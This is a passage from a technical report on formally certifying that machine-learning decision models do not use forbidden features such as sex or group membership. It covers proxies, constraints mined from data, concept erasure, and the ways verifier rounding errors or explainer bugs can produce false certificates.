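Let T be a most general reason for the decision on x, and let S contain the permitted features in T. Take any possible input y that agrees with x on S. Let z take its permitted features from y and its forbidden features from x. This z is possible because y satisfies every constraint on permitted features, x satisfies every constraint on forbidden ones, and no constraint involves both. By constrained unawareness, y and z get the same decision. Since z also agrees with x on all of T, z and x get the same decision too. Therefore y gets the same decision as x, so S is sufficient. Since T is minimal, it equals S and contains no forbidden features.

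One-hot gender meets this condition if no permitted feature depends on gender. The proof fails for the adoption agency because z might combine one family's permitted features with another's forbidden feature and describe three people who cannot exist.

The earlier proof that every model has only one minimal global sufficient reason also fails when some feature combinations are impossible. If features X and Y are always equal and the model returns X, then {X} and {Y} are both minimal sets that determine every decision. If X is forbidden, an auditor who frees X first will find {Y} and see no forbidden feature, while one who frees Y first will find {X}.

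Cooper and Bousdira also showed which constraints an auditor can safely ignore when judging a single decision. Constraints that involve only permitted features don't affect whether a decision has a most general reason free of forbidden features. Ignoring constraints that involve only forbidden features, as in the bonus example, can make a fair decision look unfair, but cannot make an unfair one look fair. Ignoring constraints that link permitted and forbidden features can cause either error.

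### The cost of checking reasons

Constrained unawareness is the easiest of the three standards to check, since it needs only the single SAT call described earlier.

Existential fairness is harder to check because the auditor has to compare reasons with one another. Even for a single decision, some set of permitted features has to be sufficient for all matching inputs, and no rival reason with a forbidden feature may strictly subsume it. For each such rival, some input has to rule it out. The question therefore has the form "some, all, some", which places it on the third level of the polynomial hierarchy (NP and coNP are on the first). Requiring this for every possible decision adds another "all" and raises the question to the fourth level.

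| Standard for the whole model | With any constraints | Easier case |
|---|---|---|
| Universal fairness | third level at most | coNP-complete if no constraint links forbidden and permitted features |
| Existential fairness | fourth level at most | coNP-complete if the constraints are loose |
| Constrained unawareness | coNP-complete | |

The third and fourth levels are upper bounds, so the problems may be easier. Solvers for formulas that mix "some" and "all" can handle such questions in principle, but Cooper and Bousdira acknowledge that the high complexity makes their definitions hard to apply.

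According to *Deriving Provably Correct Explanations for Decision Trees* (2024), finding one sufficient reason for a decision tree's output is fast without constraints but NP-hard with arbitrary ones. It remains fast if each constraint involves at most two conditions, as in "an income above $50,000 is also above $30,000" or "nobody belongs to both of these categories".

Constrained unawareness implies existential fairness under the loose constraints in the table. Constraints are loose at an input if no single forbidden value strictly subsumes the input's permitted values. They are not loose when the permitted values determine a forbidden value that also occurs with other permitted values. In the home-working example, anyone who took only one kind of leave must be a man, and a part-time employee who took both must be a woman. The constraints are therefore loose at only six of the 11 possible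 inputs.

To see why looseness is enough, suppose that a model satisfies constrained unawareness but some decision has no most general reason free of forbidden features. The permitted features determine this decision, so they contain a sufficient reason A. Some reason B that includes a forbidden feature p must then strictly subsume A. The values in A therefore determine the value of p, and B covers another possible input with the same value of p but different permitted values. The value of p by itself then strictly subsumes the permitted values, so the constraints are not loose.

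Looseness depends only on the constraints, so an auditor can check it once and use the result for every model with the same features. If the constraints are loose everywhere, the auditor can decide existential fairness with a single SAT call. If they are loose only at some inputs, the simpler test is enough for decisions on those inputs, but the auditor has to compare reasons for the rest.

A constraint can be loose even if a permitted feature always equals the forbidden one, and so reveals it, because neither strictly subsumes the other. A model that returns the forbidden feature is then existentially fair, because the permitted copy provides a permitted reason for every decision, but it is not universally fair.

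### Who decides what is possible

All of these results assume that someone knows the constraints. *Deriving Provably Correct Explanations for Decision Trees* lists three sources for them: the encoding of the data, people who know what the features mean, and patterns that a program finds in the training data. *Theories*, a documentation page for the explanation library PyXAI, describes how the software derives constraints from feature types, so the user doesn't have to write them out.

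Even constraints from an encoding require judgment. If the data contain only red, yellow and green traffic lights, it is reasonable to assume that no other colors exist, but the same assumption would be doubtful for shirts. In the bonus example, the company assumed that every employee was recorded as male or female. If an employee leaves the question blank and the software sets both M and F to false, that person gets no bonus even after achieving every goal. An analysis that uses the constraint misses this flaw because the constraint excludes cases where both values are false.

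Patterns in data are even less reliable. In *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022), Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues built a tool that searches for if-then rules with no exceptions in the training data, such as "if a person is a husband, then he is married". They applied it to 62 versions of 24 public datasets and found about 2,000 rules per version. They then compared the smallest sufficient reasons with and without these rules as constraints. The table gives the average number of features in these reasons for two types of model.

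| Dataset | Boosted trees, without rules | Boosted trees, with rules | Binarized networks, without rules | Binarized networks, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 5.02 | 2.84 | 7.51 | 3.00 |
| Compas | 3.91 | 3.09 | 4.40 | 2.79 |
| Lending | 1.99 | 1.80 | 4.36 | 2.49 |
| Recidivism | 6.04 | 4.04 | 7.01 | 4.01 |

The rules also changed which explanations counted as correct. For the binarized networks, the features SHAP selected were sufficient for the decision in 59 percent of cases without the rules and in 95 percent with them. SHAP's output was the same, but the rules excluded many counterexamples.

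On records that the tool had not seen, the rules were about 99 percent accurate on average. That is high for a prediction, but it does not justify treating exceptions as impossible. If each of 2,000 rules fails for 1 percent of new records, a new record breaks 20 rules on average, although the violations may be concentrated in a few unusual records. Audemard, Coste-Marquis and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Association Rules for Better Predictions and Better Explanations*, similarly turn rules that have no exceptions in the data into constraints, and report that some explanations became more than 96 percent smaller. A rule can qualify even if only one record supports it, as long as no record contradicts it.

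Cooper and Amgoud study the extreme version, in which the auditor treats a dataset as the complete list of possible inputs. The auditor can then find a reason quickly for any model, even one whose internals are secret, but the reason holds only for the records in the dataset. In their example, a mammal classifier is explained using a dataset that has no platypus. An explanation tool could conclude that a mouse is a mammal because it milks its young and that an eagle is not because it lays eggs. A platypus does both, so the two reasons contradict each other.

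### When a constraint turns out to be false

The college from the running example could make the same mistake. If all past applicants with good grades had passed the exam, a program could find the rule "if G, then E" and treat it as a constraint. The original admission rule would then reduce to "G" and meet all three standards of fairness. The certificate would be valid for the 12 inputs that satisfy the constraint. Nancy is not among them because she has good grades but failed the exam, and her denial is biased.

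In this case, the college could protect itself by checking each new application against the constraint and having a person review any that violate it. This works because the constraint involves only permitted features. If an applicant satisfies it, anyone with the same permitted features does too, so it cannot exclude a relevant comparison.

If a false constraint involves forbidden features, checking that the applicant satisfies it is not enough. Suppose a company refuses a bonus to women who have taken a three-month leave and gives one to everyone else. As long as only women can take this leave, the rule refuses exactly the people who have taken it, and it meets all three standards. If a new law lets men take the leave too, men who take it get the bonus and women who take it do not. A woman who has taken the leave still satisfies the old constraint, but the certificate for her decision is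 wrong because it excludes the men she should be compared with.

A change in policy can also turn a failure into a pass. If the home-working company let part-time men take both kinds of leave, its rule would also refuse the men who did. The reason {part-time, leave before, leave after} would then cover men as well as women, so {woman, part-time} would no longer subsume it. The model would become existentially fair, even though it would still refuse every part-time woman.

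An auditor checking constrained unawareness can leave out any doubtful constraint without risking a false certificate, though doing so may cause a false alarm. Leaving out a constraint can only enlarge the set of inputs, and a model that treats both inputs in every pair the same across a larger set also does so in any smaller set within it. The auditor can therefore begin without constraints and add one only when the search returns an impossible pair and someone can justify why it is impossible.

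For the two standards based on reasons, however, leaving out a true constraint can produce a false certificate, just as adding a false constraint can. The home-working rule never mentions sex, so it is universally fair if the auditor ignores the constraints, but not if the auditor includes them.

Yu and colleagues offer a partial remedy for mined rules. After computing a reason, their tool checks whether the reason holds without any rules. If it does not, the tool removes the rules one at a time and keeps only those the reason needs. A reviewer can then judge this short list instead of all 2,000 rules. If the list contains "if a person is a husband, then he is married", the reviewer can probably accept it. In the paper's six-record example, one rule is that every man who lives outside a family is separated. The reviewer should reject any certificate that depends on this rule, since many such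 men have never married.

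## Forbidden information carried by permitted features

A constraint links features without exception, but most links between permitted and forbidden features have exceptions. Suppose that 90 percent of group A and 10 percent of group B live in the north of a country. A lender's model approves every applicant from the north and refuses everyone else. Group membership is the only forbidden feature. The model has whole-model independence because changing only an applicant's group never changes the decision. Each approval has the sufficient reason {north} and each refusal has {not north}. Yet the model approves 90 percent of group A and 10 percent of group B.

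The certificate is correct, but it concerns a forbidden feature, which is a single input to the model. A ban on using group membership may be meant to cover a forbidden signal, which is information about group membership carried by any input. Here the address carries most of that signal. If the groups are the same size, anyone who sees only the decisions can guess each applicant's group correctly 90 percent of the time.

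Equal approval rates don't prove independence either. The table compares the lender's model with one that approves northerners from group A and southerners from group B, assuming 1,000 people in each group.

| | A, north | A, south | B, north | B, south | Approved in A | Approved in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 900 | 100 | 100 | 900 | | |
| First model | approve | refuse | approve | refuse | 90% | 10% |
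| Second model | approve | refuse | refuse | approve | 90% | 90% |

The second model treats the groups equally on average, but each of its decisions is biased because changing only the applicant's group would reverse it.

Danesi, Frigerio and colleagues (2026), in *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness*, collect examples of such signals from earlier research. Besides postal codes, these include employment history and spending patterns, which can stand in for race in credit scoring, and schools and extracurricular activities, which can stand in for gender in hiring. They argue that removing sensitive columns may make outcomes less fair, and they recommend that developers first train on the full dataset. Training on the group column would give up the guarantee by construction, but the lender can keep the column in its records without giving it to the model. It needs the column to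 calculate the approval rates of 90 and 10 percent.

The definitions for constrained features would detect the problem only if the link were perfect. If all of group A lived in the north and all of group B in the south, {group A} would also be a reason for each approval, so the model would not be universally fair. But if even one member of each group lives in the other region, all four combinations are possible, no constraint links the two features, and the model passes all three standards. Cooper and Bousdira describe constraints as a special case of statistical correlations and leave the general case to future work.

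### A reason that fits only men

Sonna and Grastien, in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, give a logical definition of a proxy. Let K be the known constraints. A permitted feature q is a proxy for a forbidden feature p if there is some context, meaning a condition that involves neither q nor p, for which all of the following hold:

- K and the context do not determine the value of p.
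- K, the context and a particular value of q together do determine it.
- At least one possible person satisfies K and the context and has that value of q.

The formula printed for the middle condition appears to contain a misprint. Its "does not entail" sign means that p must remain undetermined, but according to the text below the formula, the value of q lets someone infer the value of p, and a later proof depends on this. Taken literally, the formula would make almost any unrelated feature a proxy.

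Their example is a small one-layer neural network trained on a version of the German credit data with ten yes-or-no features. In these data, no woman is both single and applying for a car loan. Among car loan applicants, being single therefore implies being a man, so marital status acts as a proxy for gender.

The network classifies Yahya, a single man who wants a car loan, as a good credit risk. His sufficient reason consists of his age, savings, loan duration, loan purpose and marital status. It does not include his gender, so an auditor who relied on Theorem 4 would clear the decision. But under the constraint, only men can match this reason. Sonna and Grastien call such a reason a "factor of proxy discrimination". They count a decision as biased if each of its reasons either contains the forbidden feature or is such a factor.

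They conclude that Yahya received a good rating primarily because of his gender, but the example does not establish this. The paper gives only one of his reasons, and others might fit women too. The constraint is also doubtful. The paper's appendix explains the decision on Hawa, a single woman who wants a car loan. She has all five values in Yahya's reason, and the network also classifies her as a good risk. If applicants like Hawa exist, Yahya's reason also fits some women. The constraint has the same weakness as the rules Yu and colleagues mined from data.

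Sonna and Grastien also prove that whenever a proxy exists, two models can agree on every possible person and still get opposite results on the usual test for bias. For example, one model could ignore gender and approve Yahya, while a second differs only in refusing a woman whose other features are all the same as Yahya's. According to the constraint, she can't exist, so the two models make the same decision about everyone who can. But when an auditor changes only Yahya's gender, the first model still approves and the second refuses, so only the second is judged biased.

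Sonna and Grastien take this as evidence that the usual definition of bias is inadequate when features are linked. Constrained unawareness compares only possible people, so it always gives two such models the same verdict. That verdict is reliable only if the constraint is.

Their definition of a proxy also requires certainty. In the north and south example, an address is not a proxy for group membership, because both groups live in both regions. It would become one only in a context where the link has no exceptions, such as an occupation whose northern members all belong to group A.

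The paper adds a separate test of fairness, which compares people with equivalent "aptitude" instead of identical features. For Yahya, the researchers keep age, savings and loan duration the same but let loan purpose and marital status differ. His female counterpart is not single, and the network classifies her as a good risk too, so they conclude that it treats Yahya fairly even though they consider the decision biased. This conclusion depends on which men and women count as equivalent, which someone has to decide before a solver can check anything.

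### Forbidding more features

An auditor can deal with proxies by adding them to the forbidden features and using the same tests as before, but has to decide which features to add. Cooper and Bousdira reject the simplest rule, adding every feature that a constraint links to a forbidden one. Only employed women can be on maternity leave, so under this rule forbidding gender could also forbid employment, although employment does not depend on gender.

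One proposal uses a causal graph, in which an arrow runs from each feature to the features it helps cause. A model satisfies the proposed criterion, "fairness through causal independence", if its decisions can be written as a function of variables that can't be reached from a forbidden feature by following the arrows. For example, suppose gender is forbidden, and arrows run from gender and from employment to maternity leave. Maternity leave becomes forbidden because it can be reached from gender, while employment stays permitted because it can't. The criterion is a purely logical version of counterfactual fairness, an earlier definition that uses probabilities.

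Whether the lender's model may use an applicant's address depends on why the groups live where they do. If past housing discrimination kept members of group B out of the north, the graph has an arrow from group to address, and the model may not use the address. If group and address both depend on where a person's grandparents settled, the graph might instead have arrows from the grandparents' home to each of them and none between them. The address would then stay permitted, although it would reveal just as much about the applicant's group.

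The criterion can also forbid features that a lender has good reason to use. If gender affects people's careers, and careers affect income, there is a path from gender to income. Without considering income, a lender would have little basis for judging whether an applicant can repay a loan. Cooper and Bousdira point to "resolving variables", which a forbidden feature influences in a way that practitioners accept as nondiscriminatory. They leave experts in each field to decide which variables qualify.

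A solver can prove that a model does not use any feature on the enlarged list, but it can't prove that the causal graph is right. If the graph omits a real arrow, the model may pass the check while using a proxy. If it contains a false arrow, the developer may have to give up a useful feature for no reason.

### Certifying only direct use

The other response is to accept that the certificate covers only direct use of the forbidden feature, and to measure outcomes separately. In the example, counting approvals in each group is enough to find the gap between 90 and 10 percent.

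The law makes a related distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favorably because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral-looking criterion that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. European Union law prohibits both in areas such as employment. The US federal credit rule, without its effects test, mainly covers direct use and deliberate proxies.

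A certificate of independence is therefore useful evidence that the model did not use the forbidden feature directly, but it does not rule out indirect discrimination. It also can't show whether the lender chose "north" as a stand-in for group A, because a lender that operates only in the north could have the same rule, and its model would get the same certificate.

### When the features are words

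In a loan application, the group has its own column, but information about gender has no fixed position in a job application letter. It may come from a first name, a pronoun or the name of a sports team.

In *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021) compute sufficient reasons made of words for small neural networks that classify movie reviews and tweets as positive or negative. If the free words, meaning those outside the reason, could take any position in the space that the networks use to represent words, the only reason would usually be the whole text. The researchers therefore compute distance-restricted reasons. For each free word, they find its k nearest words and draw the smallest box that contains them. A reason guarantees the prediction as long as every free word stays in its box, so replacing any or all of the free words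 with any of their k nearest words cannot change the prediction.

Users can require a reason to include or exclude particular words. By a version of Theorem 4 for the boxes, a prediction is biased exactly when every reason includes at least one protected word. The researchers treat proper names as protected and give two examples of biased predictions from a network that reads ten words and is right 80 percent of the time. One review mentions the movie *Austin Powers in Goldmember*, and the other names Salma Hayek and Julie Taymor.

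Requiring a reason to include certain words helps repair explanations from other tools. La Malfa and colleagues tested anchors, which are sets of words that make a prediction highly likely without guaranteeing it, on one movie-review network. On average, the prediction stayed the same for 99.6 percent of inputs matching an anchor, but only 12.5 percent of the anchors guaranteed it when each other word could vary within a box based on its 15 nearest words. The researchers' method can turn an anchor into a guaranteed reason by adding the fewest words needed.

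The boxes contain points that do not correspond to any word, so the bias test can count a prediction as biased even if no actual change of name would reverse it. More importantly for certification, the nearest words may not include the names that matter. The researchers trained the word representations on the same sentiment task, which tends to group words by whether they suggest a positive or a negative review. If the network has learned to treat one actor's name as positive and another's as negative, the two names may be far apart. A prediction could then pass the test even though replacing one name with the other would change it.

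Even if the boxes contained every possible name, the test would cover only the words on the protected list. An employer could prove that a hiring model ignores names and pronouns in an application even though the model infers gender from "captain of the women's chess team". Adding "women's" to the list would still leave out the names of women's colleges. La Malfa and colleagues tested only 40 texts of at most 100 words each, so their results don't show how well the method would work on long documents.

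### Reasons made of prototypes

Images have a similar problem, because no single pixel indicates that a photograph shows a woman. Some researchers therefore state reasons in terms of what a network computes internally. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2026) covers networks that compare parts of an image with prototypes, which are internal representations of parts of training images. The network adds up the weighted similarity scores to choose a class. In the paper's example, the network must tell emperor penguins from royal penguins.

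| Prototype | Score for this image | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| black back | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| royal beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| yellow crests | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The total is 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network chooses royal. A standard explanation lists the prototypes with the highest scores. If it lists only the royal beak, the user learns that this prototype scored 8 and that none of the others scored higher. That is not sufficient for the prediction, because if the emperor beak scored 6 and the neck patch 7, the total for emperor would be 137 and the network would choose emperor.

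Adding the neck patch, with its score of 3, makes the explanation sufficient. The other three scores can then be at most 3. In the worst case for royal, the emperor beak and the black back each score 3, and the yellow crests score 0. This gives 81 for emperor and 95 for royal, so the network still chooses royal.

The method needs no solver, but its explanations can be long. *Towards Abductive Latent Explanations* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 200 bird species and 2,000 prototypes. The ten highest-scoring prototypes were never sufficient, and the explanations contained 427 prototypes on average. In the later paper, the average fell to 239 with a more accurate network, which is still far too many for a person to check.

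The names in the penguin table are also only for the reader's convenience. The network does not produce them, and Soria and colleagues acknowledge that prototypes have no direct link to human concepts. An auditor who wants to exclude a forbidden concept would first have to work out which prototypes represent it, and the proof does not check that judgment.

Naming the prototypes correctly would not be enough either. Suppose that one prototype in a hospital's network responds to watermarks, and that a sufficient explanation of a diagnosis leaves it out. The explanation guarantees the diagnosis only for images in which the listed prototypes keep their scores. Because the network computes all its scores from the same pixels, removing the watermark could also change those scores. The explanation would then no longer apply, and the diagnosis might change. Theorem 4 requires that the forbidden features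 can change while the permitted ones stay fixed, which is possible with pixels but generally not with prototypes.

### Named concepts and circuits

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, start instead with a vocabulary of 150 to 300 named concepts, such as "harbor" and "forest", and write captions for each. They use CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space, to turn the captions into a direction for each concept. For other vision models, they fit a linear map between the model's internal space and CLIP's. They can then erase a concept from an image's internal representation and see whether the prediction changes. An explanation is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the prediction whichever of the other concepts they erase. For one image of a ship, "harbor" alone is such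 a set.

With 200 concepts outside the set, checking this definition directly would take 2^200 tests. The researchers therefore assume that if a set of concepts is enough for the original prediction, restoring an erased concept never changes it. Under this assumption, one test with all the other concepts erased is enough. They support the assumption with experiments but do not prove it for each model. If the assumption failed, a diagnosis might stay the same when the auditor erased both "watermark" and "hospital bed" but change when the auditor erased only "watermark", and the single test would miss that change.

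The link between the concepts and the network is also measured, not proven. The linear map comes from training images, and erasing one concept can affect others. One erasure method often changed the VGG19 network's predictions even when the researchers had erased nothing, so they stopped using it for that network.

Other researchers look for circuits, the parts of a network that produce a particular behavior. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) prove that a circuit's outputs stay within a chosen tolerance of the full network's outputs for every input within a small distance of the chosen images. They give a verifier the network and the circuit with the same input, and fix the components outside the circuit at constant values.

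Depending on the dataset, between 9.5 and 46.5 percent of the circuits tested only on sampled inputs stayed within the tolerance throughout the region, compared with all of the circuits found with the verifier. The verified circuits were only slightly larger, but finding each one took between 3 and 50 minutes on average, compared with less than a second for sampling.

Suppose a component that responds to watermarks lies outside such a circuit. The proof then shows that the network's outputs near those images are almost the same as those of a circuit in which that component is constant. It does not show that the component detects watermarks, or that no component inside the circuit does. Those claims depend on separate experiments. Because the outputs only have to match within a tolerance, the circuit and the network could also rank two classes with nearly equal scores differently.

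### Removing the signal itself

Developers can use concept erasure to try to remove a forbidden signal from the network's internal representation, instead of identifying which components carry it. If the resulting representation were statistically independent of group membership, any classifier that used only that representation would approve both groups at the same rate. Whole-model independence provides no such guarantee about the signal.

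Some methods provably hide forbidden information, but only from linear predictors, which add up weighted numbers. LEACE, a widely used method, guarantees that no linear predictor of that information can do better than a constant guess on common training losses. A nonlinear classifier may still recover the information. For example, suppose a representation consists of two numbers, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and a person belongs to group A exactly when the two are equal. Neither number alone is correlated with the group, but their product is 1 for everyone in group A and −1 for everyone else.

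*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) cautions that its results on linear leakage do not guarantee complete removal. Researchers usually test nonlinear erasure methods by training a classifier to recover the concept. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) reports full erasure on this basis, using networks with up to five hidden layers in some tests. A classifier's failure is evidence that the signal is gone, but another classifier might still find it.

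Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, prove a stronger result. They train one network to produce the erased representation and another to reconstruct the original from it, given the value of the forbidden concept. If the reconstruction is perfect and the erased representation is independent of the concept, no classifier can recover the concept, and the representation keeps as much of the other information as possible. But they acknowledge that training on a finite sample is not guaranteed to meet these conditions. For an actual network, they rely on statistical tests and trained classifiers, so the erasure is again measured rather than proved.

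The theory also assumes that the information worth keeping is independent of the forbidden concept. This assumption fails in the lender's example, where the address is the model's only useful input. Any rule that converts the address into a representation independent of the group has to give northerners and southerners the same value, so the lender could no longer tell applicants apart. Simai and colleagues note that when the two kinds of information are entangled, it is impossible to perfectly erase one and perfectly preserve the other.

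An auditor can prove the link between a signal and the input when the signal has an exact definition. Suppose a hospital's software adds the same watermark to every X-ray, but at varying positions. The hospital can take an X-ray without the watermark, add the watermark at each possible position, and run the model on every version. If the diagnosis never changes, this proves that the watermark makes no difference for that X-ray at any position. A million positions would take a million runs, but the auditor would not need to interpret any prototype or circuit. No comparable procedure generates every way a photograph or letter can reveal a person's gender.

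## What can make a formal certificate wrong

Proxies limit what a correct certificate covers. A certificate can also be false, even when the theorems behind it are right, if the software made an error or the lender runs a different program from the one the auditor checked.

### Clearing needs less than convicting

An auditor can clear a decision by finding one sufficient set that contains no forbidden features. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that the deletion algorithm still produces a sufficient set if it restores every feature on which the verifier times out. If the verifier is sound, timeouts can therefore make an unbiased decision look biased, but they can't lead the auditor to clear a biased one.

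Proving by Theorem 5 that a model uses a forbidden feature is different, because the feature has to be a necessary part of the reason. Suppose the college switches to the rule "G and E", which ignores sex and hometown. An auditor explains Lisa's admission, and one call to the verifier times out.

| Feature to free | Result of the call | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| M (not male) | proof that the decision holds | M stays free |
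| R (rich hometown) | timeout | restore R |
| E (exam passed) | counterexample | restore E |
| G (good grades) | counterexample | restore G |

The result is {G, E, R}. The rule is unbiased, and the forbidden feature R is included only because of the timeout. Loose bounds can also leave unnecessary features in a set.

A padded set can still show that the model is biased if the verifier returned a counterexample for the forbidden feature. Restoring that feature's original value in the counterexample then produces a biased pair, as with Nancy and Heather earlier. Auditors should therefore record why the algorithm kept each feature.

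Anyone can check such a pair by running the model twice. There is usually no quick way to check a clearance, so software faults are most harmful there.

### Rounding errors

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round the result of each operation. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) gives an example. In the common 64-bit format, 10^20 + 2020 − 10^20 comes out as 0, because the format has too few digits to keep the 2020 when it is added to such a large number. Subtracting first and then adding 2020 gives the right answer.

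Rounding can make a model depend on a feature that cancels out on paper. Take the score

(10^20 × M + income) − 10^20 × M,

where M is 1 for men and 0 for women. In exact arithmetic the score is just the income, so a verifier that reasons about exact numbers can correctly prove that the formula ignores sex. On a computer, a woman with a monthly income of 2,020 gets a score of 2,020, and a man with the same income gets 0.

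Weights of this size would be easy to spot, but Zombori and colleagues showed that a developer can make such a flaw harder to see. They built one into a network for handwritten digits, so that the network changed its answer whenever the top left pixel was brighter than 0.05. That pixel is black in every image of the dataset, so the unmodified images never trigger the flaw. They then tested the network with MIPVerify, a verifier that is complete in theory, allowing every pixel to change by up to 0.1. Such changes could cause an error on 100 percent of the test images, but MIPVerify reported 4.38 percent, the same as for the original network.

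Their defense randomly changes every weight by up to about one part in a billion. The original network's accuracy stayed at 98.11 percent. The change switches off the hidden mechanism about half the time. In a network where the mechanism still worked, MIPVerify now found the problem for 98.3 percent of the test images. They suggest that the authority could approve the altered network instead of the original, but they expect other numerical attacks to be possible.

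Rounding can also invalidate proofs about networks that nobody has tampered with. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) dimmed test images until MIPVerify could only just prove that small changes would not alter the classification. They then searched for a small change that altered it when the network ran on real hardware. They tried 64 images on five implementations of the same operation in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. They succeeded on 8 to 18 images with each of four implementations, and on 32 with the fifth, which uses a faster method with larger rounding errors.

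Because Jia and Rinard chose images close to the decision boundary, the failure rate for ordinary inputs would be much lower. But a lender also has applicants close to the approval threshold, and a forbidden feature with a small effect can change the outcome only for them.

Demanding a safety margin makes errors less likely but does not rule them out, because a dishonest developer can scale up the scores until a rounding error exceeds the margin. Jia and Rinard discuss three more reliable remedies:

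- Exact arithmetic would have to cover both the verifier and the running network. They knew of no deep learning library that offers it, and it may be too slow.
- A verifier can include every possible rounding error in its bounds. This is more practical, but the proof then holds only for the implementation that the bounds describe. Moving the network to a chip with fewer digits can void it.
- A developer can restrict the network to coarse values, so that the verifier and the running network compute exactly the same thing. The networks with weights of +1 and −1 that Zhang and colleagues compiled are an extreme case. This may cost accuracy.

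Withholding the forbidden feature from the model avoids most of the problem, because the computer then receives identical numbers for two applicants who differ only in that feature. On parallel hardware, the order of additions can vary between runs, so even identical applications near the threshold might get different decisions, but the forbidden feature would not cause the difference.

### Faults in verifiers and explainers

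Verifiers are large programs that are hard to test because nobody knows the right answer to many hard queries. *SoundnessBench* (2024) addresses this with 26 networks containing 206 planted counterexamples, which the networks were trained to make hard for the usual quick searches to find. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included a version of this test in which every query has a counterexample, so any "proved" answer probably indicates a bug.

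The 2026 neural network verification competition awarded 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for a wrong one (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). If two tools disagree, the organizers run the claimed counterexample through the network. This exposes a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

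In 2026, the organizers also had to tighten their rules for counterexamples, requiring inputs to meet the query's constraints exactly. Earlier competitions accepted inputs that broke the constraints by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. In a search for biased pairs, such a tolerance could let two applicants' incomes differ slightly, and that difference could be what changed the decision.

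The software that computes explanations can also have bugs. In *PyXAI*, Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues present a library that computes explanations for tree-based models from the model itself, which they say ensures that the explanations are faithful. In 2025, Huang, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva reported errors in its output. The library's developers confirmed one bug in their reply, *About the paper "Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers"*. The software mishandled tied votes in random forests, where many trees vote on the class, and sometimes produced incorrect explanations. The developers fixed the bug and said such cases did not look frequent.

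A bug like this can make a biased decision look unbiased. Suppose a forest has two trees, one that votes to approve applicants with a high income and one that votes to approve men. The lender refuses applicants when the vote is tied. A man with a high income gets both votes. If the explainer wrongly treats a tie as an approval, it will report {high income} as a sufficient reason, with no mention of sex. But a woman with the same income gets one vote, and the lender refuses her.

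The developers attribute most of the other reported errors to a difference in definitions. PyXAI builds explanations from the conditions inside the trees, such as "A > 5", instead of from the input's exact feature values. In their example, a model gives a positive result if

(A > 5 and not A > 30) or (A > 5 and not B).

For a person with A = 25 and B false, one of PyXAI's explanations is "A > 5 and not B". Under the definition used in this report's theorems, {A} is the only sufficient reason, because A = 25 settles the result by itself. If B were forbidden, an auditor who saw only PyXAI's explanation might wrongly call this decision biased. The explanation does correctly show that the model uses B, which decides the result for everyone with A above 30. An auditor has to know which definition a tool uses before applying a theorem to its output.

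An auditor can guard against a faulty explainer by having a second, independent verifier check that the final set of features is sufficient. This check takes one query, while explaining an image may take hundreds. Only this last check has to be right for the clearance to be valid.

### Proofs that a second program can check

Some verifiers also produce a proof that a simpler program can check. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that verifiers are usually too complex to be proved correct, so the aim is to trust only the checker.

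The hiring network from an earlier section shows what such a proof contains. Suppose the claim is that the network hires every man with an interview score s of at least 3 and at most five years of experience y. If the network's second neuron is active, a man's output is

0.6s − 0.16y − 0.6.

A counterexample would need an output of 0 or less. If the neuron is active, multiplying "s is at least 3" by 0.6 and "y is at most 5" by 0.16 shows that the output is at least 1.8 − 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.4, which contradicts that requirement. The multipliers 0.6 and 0.16 are the proof for this case. If the neuron is inactive, the output is 0.4s + 0.24y + 0.1, which is at least 1.3, and the multipliers are 0.4 and 0.24. The Farkas lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints is contradictory.

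*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) applies this idea to full networks. The proof is a tree that repeats the verifier's case splits, with a list of multipliers at the end of each branch. The checker goes through the tree, multiplying and adding. If a rounding error caused a false conclusion on a branch, the check fails there and the user gets a warning.

The main drawback is size, because the proof for a hard query can need a huge number of cases. If all such proofs could be kept short, NP would equal coNP, which most computer scientists doubt. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports average reductions of 37 to 82 percent in proof size and 30 to 88 percent in checking time.

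The checker can also have faults. The first checker for Marabou, a widely used verifier, was written in C++, and its rounding raised doubts. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) presents a replacement written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and a formal proof that the checking method is correct. More reliable checking is slower, so an earlier version, described in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), let users skip parts of the check. Anyone who does so has to trust the verifier for those parts.

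Even after a full check, the auditor still trusts Imandra, the translation of the network into constraints, and the wording of the query. The proof is also about the network as an exact formula, so it rules out rounding errors in the verifier but not in the computer that makes the lender's decisions.

### Explainers proved correct

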